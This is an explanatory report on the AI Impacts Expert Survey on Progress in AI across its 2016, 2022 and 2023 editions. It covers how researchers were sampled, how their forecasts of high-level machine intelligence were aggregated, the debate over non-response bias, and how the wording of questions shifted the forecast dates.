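# The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2023

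## What the surveys are and who ran them

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys on the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends them to people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. The best-known question is when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. Other questions cover how fast AI will progress after that, whether the outcome will be good or bad for humanity, and when machines will be able to do particular tasks and jobs. AI Impacts used nearly the same questions each time and received answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A fourth round followed in 2024. Each edition is named for the year people answered it, which is often not the year the results were published.

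### Why AI Impacts began asking

Katja Grace has led every edition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended an early grant of $49,310 for AI Impacts. The project summary in Kumar's *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (2016) explains that the group exists because many experts thought that within a century AI would be able to do almost anything a human can, yet there was very little research on when this would happen, what would follow, or how to make it go well.

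A few people had asked experts the question in earlier surveys, in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on the last two, and the 2016 team thanked him for inspiring theirs. By the end of March 2016 the team was developing the questionnaire. Grace (2016), in *Concrete AI tasks bleg*, asked readers to suggest things that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. Defeating one of the best Go players over five games would have suited her list a little earlier, she remarked, but the program AlphaGo had done it that month.

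In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) questioned whether AI researchers can predict progress in their field. They cited a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did, and granted that AI may seem even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But they also noted that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. They added that an average of many predictions can do much better than one forecaster picked at random. That is a reason to prefer the average to any one researcher's guess, but it doesn't show how accurate the average is. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Grace, she treats the guesses as only weak evidence.

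In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she later gave two reasons for collecting the guesses even if they are unreliable. First, a survey can test the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Second, a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated ones of whoever is deciding. The first reason is stronger, because a survey is direct evidence of what researchers believe, regardless of how AI develops.

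### Three editions and their publication

Grace and John Salvatier ran the 2016 edition for AI Impacts with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The preprint, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), listed Zhang at Yale, Evans at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Dafoe at both. It appeared almost a year after the last answers came in. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) explained that the team had kept quiet for fear of making the results less newsworthy to academic publishers. According to Grace, the paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world that year.

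Zhang, Dafoe and others ran a separate survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of the main milestone. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) therefore describes much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable, and the 2019 survey does not count as an edition of the series. In 2022 AI Impacts went back to the 2016 questions with few changes. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey, and Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Salvatier analysed the answers. They published a report online within about a day of closing the questionnaire, before they had analysed all the answers. As a result, Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a headline year of 2059, while the later journal paper gives 2060. Both figures are still in circulation and describe the same answers.

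The 2023 edition had a larger team. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists six authors, including Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, a psychologist at the University of Bonn, and Jan Brauner, a computer scientist at Oxford. The ethics committee at Bonn approved the project, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance. The team released the results as a preprint in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and appeared only in October 2025. A forecast quoted from a 2025 paper may therefore come from answers given in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

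| Edition | Fieldwork | Team | Funders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Grace and Salvatier (AI Impacts); Dafoe, Zhang and Evans (Oxford and Yale) | Future of Humanity Institute; Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy Project | Preprint, May 2017; *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, July 2018 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Grace, Weinstein-Raun, Stein-Perlman and Salvatier | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund (named jointly for 2022 and 2023) | Web report, August 2022; *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025 |
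| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | Grace, Stewart, Thomas and Weinstein-Raun, with Sandkühler (Bonn) and Brauner (Oxford); Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and Korzekwa joined as authors of the journal paper | As for 2022 | Preprint, January 2024; *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025 |

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, encouraged the 2022 survey and was expected to pay for it. It is not in the column of funders because FTX went bankrupt before the fund paid.

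Most of these funders give money to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, so a sceptic may wonder whether they got the answers they wanted. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that she has little incentive to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which she does to keep the sample from being skewed. Her reply addresses deliberate slanting, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that people who share their funders' outlook may write questions that reflect it even without an incentive. The better protection against that is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised answers, so outsiders can redo the analysis, as at least one, Tom Adamczewski, has done.

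### The two milestones

The survey's main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If machines could keep books better and more cheaply than accountants, bookkeeping would count as a task machines can do, even if every firm kept its accountant out of habit. If machines could do everything except wire a new house, HLMI would not yet have arrived. Respondents also disregard any advantage that comes from simply being human, as it does for a member of a jury.

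The 2016 team deliberately set this high bar. They started from the definition that Vincent Müller and Bostrom had used in 2012–13, which required a machine only to carry out most professions about as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they raised the bar partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured something fairly modest. Other things equal, the older definition should give earlier dates, so forecasts from before 2016 are not directly comparable with the ESPAI ones.

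The second milestone is *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines could replace everyone except surgeons, FAOL would occur only when somebody could build a machine that did surgeons' work better and more cheaply, even if no hospital bought one.

The surveys ask about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which sound like the same event. AI Impacts wanted to approach human-level AI from several directions in case the wording of any one question affected the answers, and the wording did matter a great deal. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet in all three editions, the forecast for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for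 HLMI. A headline about when AI will "outperform humans" therefore needs to specify which forecast is meant.

### From one person's answer to a 50% year

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. Someone might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. For a person answering in 2023, those pairs can be plotted as points at 2028, 2043 and 2073. A smooth line drawn through or near the points is a *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The line can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2043.

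To get the *aggregate forecast*, AI Impacts fits such a curve to every respondent's answers and then averages the curves, one year at a time. If three people give HLMI by 2040 chances of 5%, 25% and 90%, the aggregate for 2040 is 40%. In symbols, with *n* respondents and *Fᵢ*(*t*) for the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival by year *t*, the aggregate is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)] / *n*.

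The *50% year* is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. If Ana gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and Ben gives it 20%, their average is 50%, so their joint 50% year is 2047. Ana herself might give HLMI a 50% chance by 2035, and Ben might do so by 2080.

A *horizon* is the number of years from the survey to the forecast year. The year 2061 was 45 years away for people answering in 2016, and 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. Comparisons between editions need to separate the horizon from the forecast year, because one can change while the other stays the same. If a person answers "in thirty years" every time, the horizon is constant but the forecast year gets later with each survey. Answering "2060" every time keeps the year fixed while the horizon shrinks.

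### Why a 50% year is not a date that researchers agree on

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from the 2023 survey, before any curve-fitting. For the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For a 50% probability, the median answer was 20 years, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50. Counted from 2023, the range between those two percentiles is 2030 to 2073, and nearly a third of the answers were at or beyond its ends.

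The other half of the respondents were asked for probabilities over fixed spans of time, and their answers varied just as widely. Their median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, with 4% at the 15th percentile and 75% at the 85th. Some of them think HLMI by 2043 is a remote possibility and others think it is likely, so an average of the two groups would match few people's opinions.

The 50% year also differs from the median of the respondents' own even-odds dates, though many readers will assume they are the same. In 2016, the median among respondents who gave such a date was 2057, while the aggregate year was 2061. In 2023, the median was 20 years away and the aggregate was 24. These gaps are small, and they arise partly because only half the sample gave dates directly, while the aggregate pools everyone. But the two quantities measure different things, so they won't necessarily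 stay close.

The aggregate forecast spans many decades. Adamczewski calculated, using the original method, that the 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the fair chance that HLMI arrives much earlier or much later.

In the published graphs, the band of statistical uncertainty is thinner around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 curve. Grace and colleagues caution that this reflects the larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and does not mean that opinions converged. Respondents seem to underrate the disagreement. In 2023 the team asked 671 of them how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% chose "not much" while 10% chose "a lot".

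### The puzzle

In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. That date moved only to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later.

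## Choosing and reaching the respondents

The average answer to a survey can shift because people change their minds or because different people respond. To tell which happened, a reader needs to know who the respondents were, how AI Impacts found them and who declined to reply.

### Why recent authors

For every edition, AI Impacts drew its *sampling frame*, the list of people it might invite, from researchers who had published at leading venues the previous year. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the 2016 and 2022 editions used two of the most prestigious, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 2023 edition added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts, researchers rank ICLR alongside NeurIPS and ICML. They often consider AAAI and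 IJCAI, which take papers on a wider range of AI topics, slightly less prestigious.

Such a list is attractive because outsiders can check it. Peer reviewers decided who got onto it, for reasons unrelated to the survey. If AI Impacts had picked experts by reputation, or let colleagues pass the questionnaire to one another, its own contacts could have unintentionally shaped the sample.

Publishing a paper at NeurIPS shows that someone can do machine learning research. There is general doubt about whether researchers can forecast, and Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may also know little about the non-technical forces that affect AI. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers every human task, most of which have nothing to do with the respondents' own research.

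Anyone with a single co-authored paper can qualify, so the sampling frame includes many people early in their careers. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career, and the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their main area of AI. The frame excludes engineers who build AI systems without writing papers and company researchers whose employers keep their work private.

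In their paper on the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues also noted that authors at NIPS and ICML represent machine learning, but not AI as a whole. They had some evidence that this made little difference to the forecast dates. Toby Walsh had put an almost identical HLMI question to broader groups in 2017, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning authors. These differences are small given that individuals disagree by decades, but they don't show whether the groups would agree on questions other than timing.

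### From names to answers

In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The *response rate* is the share of people successfully contacted who answered at least one question.

Another group was also running a survey in 2022, so AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 to each project. Halving the list at random makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. AI Impacts then looked for addresses in the conference papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys. It invited about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) responded.

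That half-list was more than two and a half times as long as the whole 2016 list, so the number of reachable authors at the same two conferences had grown roughly fivefold. Most people eligible in 2022 therefore can't have been eligible in 2016, so "AI researchers" refers to largely different people in the two editions. AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the separate 2019 one, and asked them the questions they had seen before. Comparing their answers over time can help separate changes of mind from differences between earlier respondents and newcomers.

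For 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. About 3,270 people opened the questionnaire and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. More than half of those who opened it had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held similar opinions.

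| Edition | Sampling frame | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | All authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The response rate falls with each edition, but the drop from 2022 to 2023 is partly an artefact of counting anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. In 2022, 536 people (73% of respondents) finished the questionnaire, compared with 2,650 (95%) in 2023. The share of people contacted who finished it rose slightly, from about 13% to 14%.

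The 2023 survey's response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, in which the median response rate was 26% but longer invitation lists tended to bring lower rates. The expected rate for a list of over 20,000 people was around 10%. Still, more than five out of six people contacted didn't respond, and the results could be biased if they think differently from those who did.

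### Vague emails, reminders and $50

AI Impacts tried to give people reasons to answer that were unrelated to their opinions, and to withhold details that might attract or repel people with strong opinions. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 email described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and promised that the results would be anonymous. However, it named some of the team and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

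The 2023 team announced the survey in advance to a pilot group on 5 October and to everyone else on 10 October, and discussed it with researchers who wrote back with concerns. Most people received the invitation on 15 October and four reminders over the next eight days. The team estimated that the questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes.

Reminders seem to raise response rates considerably. AI Impacts reports that early batches of invitations in 2022 had response rates of 8 to 9%, about half of what the survey reached after several reminders.

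The pilot also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. AI Impacts put all the addresses in random order, offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and offered nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Depending on their country, respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, though the payment company couldn't send rewards to some respondents. Grace later spoke of sending $50 to about 2,000 people, at a cost of around $100,000.

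Less is known about payment in the earlier editions. The 2016 paper mentions "a financial reward" without an amount, and the main report on the 2022 edition doesn't mention payment at all. In an online discussion in January 2024, Grace wrote that she had tried offering $100 "last year", probably for the 2022 edition, and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She gave no numbers, and it would be odd if $50 attracted people and $100 put them off, so her remark is weak evidence about the effect of larger payments.

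Paying respondents should weaken selection by opinion, because someone with no interest in the future of AI may still want $50. It may also introduce selection by income, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer at a technology company.

### Who answered and who did not

Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of imbalance by comparing random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. They used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, citation count, place of work and the year they started a doctorate. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the overall rate, or about one in ten, and people in Asia answered at 84% of it.

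A missing group distorts the forecast only if its members would have answered differently. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so fuller participation from Asia would have made the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI slightly earlier. Women generally gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

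Citation count and time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts for HLMI. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison split a little over 200 people, the sampled respondents who had received the HLMI question, into four groups, so only a large difference would have been detectable. The shortage of industry researchers is perhaps the most awkward gap, because companies build the largest models and their staff may see results before anyone publishes them.

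The 2016 team had made a similar comparison, between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. (The paper doesn't explain why it has data on 406 respondents when it counts 352 elsewhere.) Grace and colleagues called the differences small, which understates some of them. Respondents had an average of 2,741 citations, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents. They had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years earlier, compared with 11.1 years for non-respondents. Women were 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. The two groups were fairly similar in region, the one characteristic strongly linked to HLMI dates in that edition, with 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents having studied in Asia as undergraduates.

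AI Impacts asked respondents directly about their interest in the subject, since none of the above measures it. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues conclude that people with an ideological stake in the future of AI can't have been a large part of the sample.

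The figures support that, with a qualification. "A great deal" was the top of five options, and the one below it, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. On the question about social impacts, 1,113 people, or about four in ten respondents, chose one of these two options. So although few respondents were committed enthusiasts, many already had opinions. The share choosing the top option had also held steady since 2016, when 8% chose it on a question about the timing of HLMI. That share should have risen if the survey's growing fame had attracted more enthusiasts.

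### The objection that worried researchers answer more often

Grace posted the 2023 results online as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and within four hours a commenter called lilly had raised the main objection to them. Many AI researchers don't seem very worried about the risks of AI, lilly argued, and they may not have bothered to open the survey. Because they would have answered differently, their absence would make the profession look more alarmed than it is. The commenter added that leading medical journals generally want response rates of at least 60% from the surveys they publish. The same suspicion reached a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, where a subheading described the survey as possibly "biased toward an alarmist perspective".

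Simple arithmetic shows how much such a bias could matter. Suppose that people who hold a certain view are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. If a share *s* of respondents hold the view, the share *p* among everyone invited is

*p* = *s* / [*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)].

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. If people with that view were one and a half times as likely as others to respond, the share among invited authors would be 29%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17%. The largest imbalance in the demographic comparison, for industry, corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. A bias of that strength would noticeably change the published percentage, but it would have to be far stronger to mean that few invited authors held this view.

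Grace answered the objection at length in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and some have written to check that their colleagues had been invited. But she argues that there are too few safety researchers to account for the results, using the 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" about social impacts as a rough upper limit on their share.

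She also argues that if the subject of human extinction put many people off, some of them would quit when they reached it, since most recipients don't know the survey covers it until they have started. But 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of the people who saw it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages before having to give an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction.

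Grace also works through a worst case for 2023, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped a question about extinction. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still a 5% chance. The possible bias is larger for 2022. If the 27% who didn't finish that year were the least worried, the true median would be near the 31st percentile of the answers from those who did.

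Recipients might still have recognised the people behind the survey. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar across the combinations of logos. They varied more with the affiliations named, but the differences made sense to her only as noise. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email and sending it in tiny batches. It would probably have revealed a large effect but could easily have missed a modest one. Her other evidence comes from the 2016 survey, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. The response rate was higher then, and the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was also 5%.

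The most persuasive part of the reply is about respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the full sample. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they are worried about it.

One table in the journal paper appears to contradict this. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of people who had thought little. A gap that large would make the mix of respondents matter a great deal, but the 71% figure is probably an error. If it were right, the two groups would contain about 1,000 people who gave more than a 10% chance. That is nearly everyone in the survey who gave at least 10%,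 so almost none would be left among the hundreds who had given the subject moderate thought. In another table in the same appendix, the median is 5% both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less.

### The comparison with the London survey

Grace compares her methods with those of another survey, which Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran in summer 2024. They asked AI researchers about their values and their hopes for the technology, and published the results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The survey had 4,260 respondents, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In a later paper from the same survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues say they think it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

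Grace says it was 53% larger than the 2023 edition but had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 edition. She also says that its report described no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were apparently excluded.

If those criticisms are accurate, ESPAI is the better-conducted survey, and its smaller sample is no disadvantage, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a skew in who replies. But the comparison can't show that a 15% response rate is enough, and the two teams reached different conclusions. Writing for the London team, Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The two teams asked different questions, so the disagreement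 could come from wording alone, but it could also come from a difference in who answered.

### Biases the checks could miss

Nobody knows what the non-respondents think. The demographic comparison covers public information, such as citations and employers, and two people who match on all of it can still disagree about AI. The evidence from respondents who had thought little about the subject has a similar limit, because they also chose to answer. People who had thought equally little about it and didn't respond may be more dismissive.

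That evidence is also reassuring only about the median. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5%, so the median can stay the same while opinion shifts on either side of it. A skewed sample can more easily distort averages and statements such as "38% gave at least a 10% chance".

Most of the argument about selection has been over whether worried researchers were more likely to respond, but a different kind of selection matters more for the dates. The invitation did not reveal the questions about risk, but it did announce a survey on the future of AI progress, and a researcher who regards human-level AI as a fantasy might well ignore such an email. The 50% year would then be too early, whether or not the respondents were worried. The low share of respondents who had thought a great deal about HLMI is evidence against an extreme version of this bias, but someone can expect rapid progress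 without having thought about it much.

Grace lists non-response among the survey's weaknesses and says that her team could do more to measure it, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If a payment that brought in many more people left the answers unchanged, there would be much less reason to suspect a serious bias. The 2023 pilot was a small step towards such a test, but its unpaid half had only 1,003 people, which would yield about a hundred answers at the usual response rates.

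Comparisons between editions are more reliable than any single forecast date. If optimists about AI progress were over-represented to the same degree each time, every forecast would be too early, but the change between editions would be roughly right. However, the 2023 survey differed from the 2022 survey in more than its venues. ChatGPT had made the future of AI a public controversy, and the 2022 survey had received considerable press coverage. Either could have changed who was willing to spend 15 minutes on the questions.

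## Writing the questions and dealing them out

The wording of a question can change the average answer even when the respondents are the same. In 2016 AI Impacts found that seemingly minor differences between questions moved forecasts by decades. It has asked nearly the same questions since, so any distortion from the wording should affect every edition in roughly the same way.

### What a respondent saw

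The 2022 questionnaire had seven numbered parts. In its introduction, AI Impacts estimated that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes and told respondents to "just give us your current best guesses".

The first part was about timing, and most respondents got the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its definition requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" meant respondents did not have to guess how long employers, regulators and customers would take to accept a machine that already works.

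Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 if research continues, but also sees a one-in-five chance that a war or an economic collapse will stop research before HLMI arrives. Their overall probability for 2050 is then 40%. The published HLMI dates are therefore somewhat earlier than the dates respondents would give if they allowed for such disruptions. The wording doesn't make clear whether a government ban on advanced AI would count as a disruption.

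The remaining respondents got a set of questions about jobs. They first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Full automation of labor (FAOL) came up only after these questions. It requires that suitable machines "could be built" for every occupation. The instruction about feasibility appeared here too, but the assumption about undisrupted science did not.

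In the second and third parts, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimated how likely it was to speed up technological progress dramatically and how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run.

In the fourth part, each respondent answered one of three sets of questions. One set was about what drives AI progress, for instance how much less progress there would have been with half as many researchers. Another was about how respondents' views compared with other people's. The third was about how long respondents had worked in their own research area and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts included the third set as an indirect way to forecast human-level AI. For example, if an area has covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it will need fifteen more at the same pace.

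The fifth part contained four narrow tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee or writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

The sixth part was about safety. Some respondents assessed an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. Others rated how much priority society should give to AI safety research. Some respondents then gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar. The last part covered respondents' backgrounds. After most sets of questions, respondents could comment on how they had interpreted them.

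### Why most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers

The survey had too many questions to answer in 15 minutes, so the software gave each person a random selection. When a question has few answers, it is usually because few people received it. AI Impacts reports that even the question people skipped most often in 2023, about when machines could replace AI researchers, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it.

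| Question in 2023 | Answers | Share of the 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 97% |
| Timing of HLMI | 1,714 | 62% |
| Concern about eleven scenarios | 1,345 | 48% |
| Priority of AI safety research | 1,329 | 48% |
| Timing of FAOL | 774 | 28% |
| Disagreement with other researchers | 671 | 24% |
| Each narrow task | about 250 | 9% |

Grace and colleagues decided how many people should get each question by weighing its importance and how much a larger sample would improve the estimate. Because they chose the recipients at random, the 774 people who answered about FAOL are as representative of all respondents as the 1,714 who answered about HLMI, but their average is less precise. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so if opinions vary equally on two questions, a forecast from 250 answers has about 2.6 times the random error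 of one from 1,714.

The problem was worse in 2016, when Grace and colleagues had between 24 and 52 answers for each task, 259 for HLMI and 97 for FAOL. So if the forecast for a single task changed by a year or two between 2016 and a later edition, the change may be noise.

Random assignment also lets the survey test how the wording of a question affects the answers. If two randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the wording rather than from one group having more optimists.

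### What stayed the same and what AI Impacts added

For the first edition, the team developed its questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. AI Impacts says it also asked people to talk through a draft aloud, explaining what they thought each question meant and how they were reaching an answer. This can reveal misunderstandings before the survey goes out, though respondents' answers still depended heavily on wording.

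The definitions of HLMI and FAOL, the four occupations, the 32 tasks and most of the questions about consequences and safety have been in all three editions. The team kept every task on the list, even those it thought AI could already do. It updated a few descriptions between 2016 and 2022. For example, the 2016 questionnaire said that neural Turing machines, a type of neural network with an external memory, had not managed to learn a certain kind of sorting. The 2022 version limited this claim to the original neural Turing machines.

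The main addition in 2022 was a pair of questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One gave AI advances in general as the cause, and the other specified human inability to control AI. AI Impacts wanted to know what respondents had in mind when they gave a probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, since the older question mentioned extinction only as an example.

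The 2023 edition added more:

- seven tasks: wiring a new house, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, building a website that takes payments, finding and patching a security flaw, giving an existing language model further training, replicating a machine learning study, and conducting and writing up a new one;
- questions about what AI systems will be like, including eleven possible traits of systems in 2043 and whether users in 2028 will be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices;
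- a question about how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, from false information to mass unemployment;
- a question about which rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic;
- a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

The team also tried a small change to the question on safety research. Half of the respondents who got this question saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost the same, so Grace and colleagues combined them.

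AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023. Earlier questions can influence later answers, so the 2022 and 2023 results are slightly less comparable, even where the wording is identical.

### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts asks about every date in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in the number of years until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. In the *fixed-years framing*, they see three spans of time and fill in the probability that the milestone will arrive within each.

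Imagine a respondent called Carla with settled views on when HLMI will arrive. Depending on which version she received, she would complete one of these columns:

| Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|
| 10% chance: in 10 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance: in 30 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance: in 80 years | Within 40 years: 60% |

Her answers all fit a single curve that rises from 10% at ten years to 30% at twenty, 50% at thirty, 60% at forty and 90% at eighty. Either column would give AI Impacts three points on that curve, so for someone like Carla the framing would hardly matter. She would actually see only one column, because the software assigns each person a framing at random and uses it throughout the questionnaire to avoid confusion.

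The 40 years in the second column began as a mistake. For occupations and narrow tasks, the spans are 10, 20 and 50 years. HLMI should have had the same ones, but AI Impacts explains that a typo in 2016 turned the 50 into 40. The team kept the error in later editions so that the answers would remain comparable. (The 2018 paper on the first edition adds to the confusion by giving the spans as 10, 25 and 50 years, which matches neither version.)

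Keeping the typo was sensible, but it means that respondents in the fixed-years framing never say how likely HLMI is beyond 40 years, so the later part of their forecasts depends on the curve that AI Impacts fits to their answers. It also means that their probabilities for HLMI and FAOL are directly comparable only at 10 and 20 years.

### How much the framing changes the forecast

Real respondents are less consistent than Carla. In 2023, the combined forecast of the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, by 2040. For the 837 people in the fixed-years framing, the combined forecast reached 50% within 34 years, by 2057. The published year of 2047 comes from giving both framings equal weight.

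The same thing happens with narrow tasks. The 2016 list included handling telephone banking as well as human operators do. The median forecast was a 90% chance within 10 years among people who were given probabilities, but only 40% among those who were given time spans. Only 31 people answered about this task, so the exact figures mean little, but the fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts for most of the other tasks.

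For HLMI, the effect has appeared in every edition. In 2016, people in the fixed-probabilities framing gave 50% dates about 29% nearer than those in the other framing, after adjusting for region, citations, seniority and gender. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.044) and could have been due to chance. But Grace found the effect again in 2022, with horizons of 29 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 46 in the other, and it appeared a third time in 2023, which is hard to attribute to chance.

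Answers under the two framings were 17 years apart in both 2022 and 2023, and the horizon fell by 12 years under each framing. The choice of framing therefore doesn't explain the shift between those editions, even though it changes the date by more than that shift.

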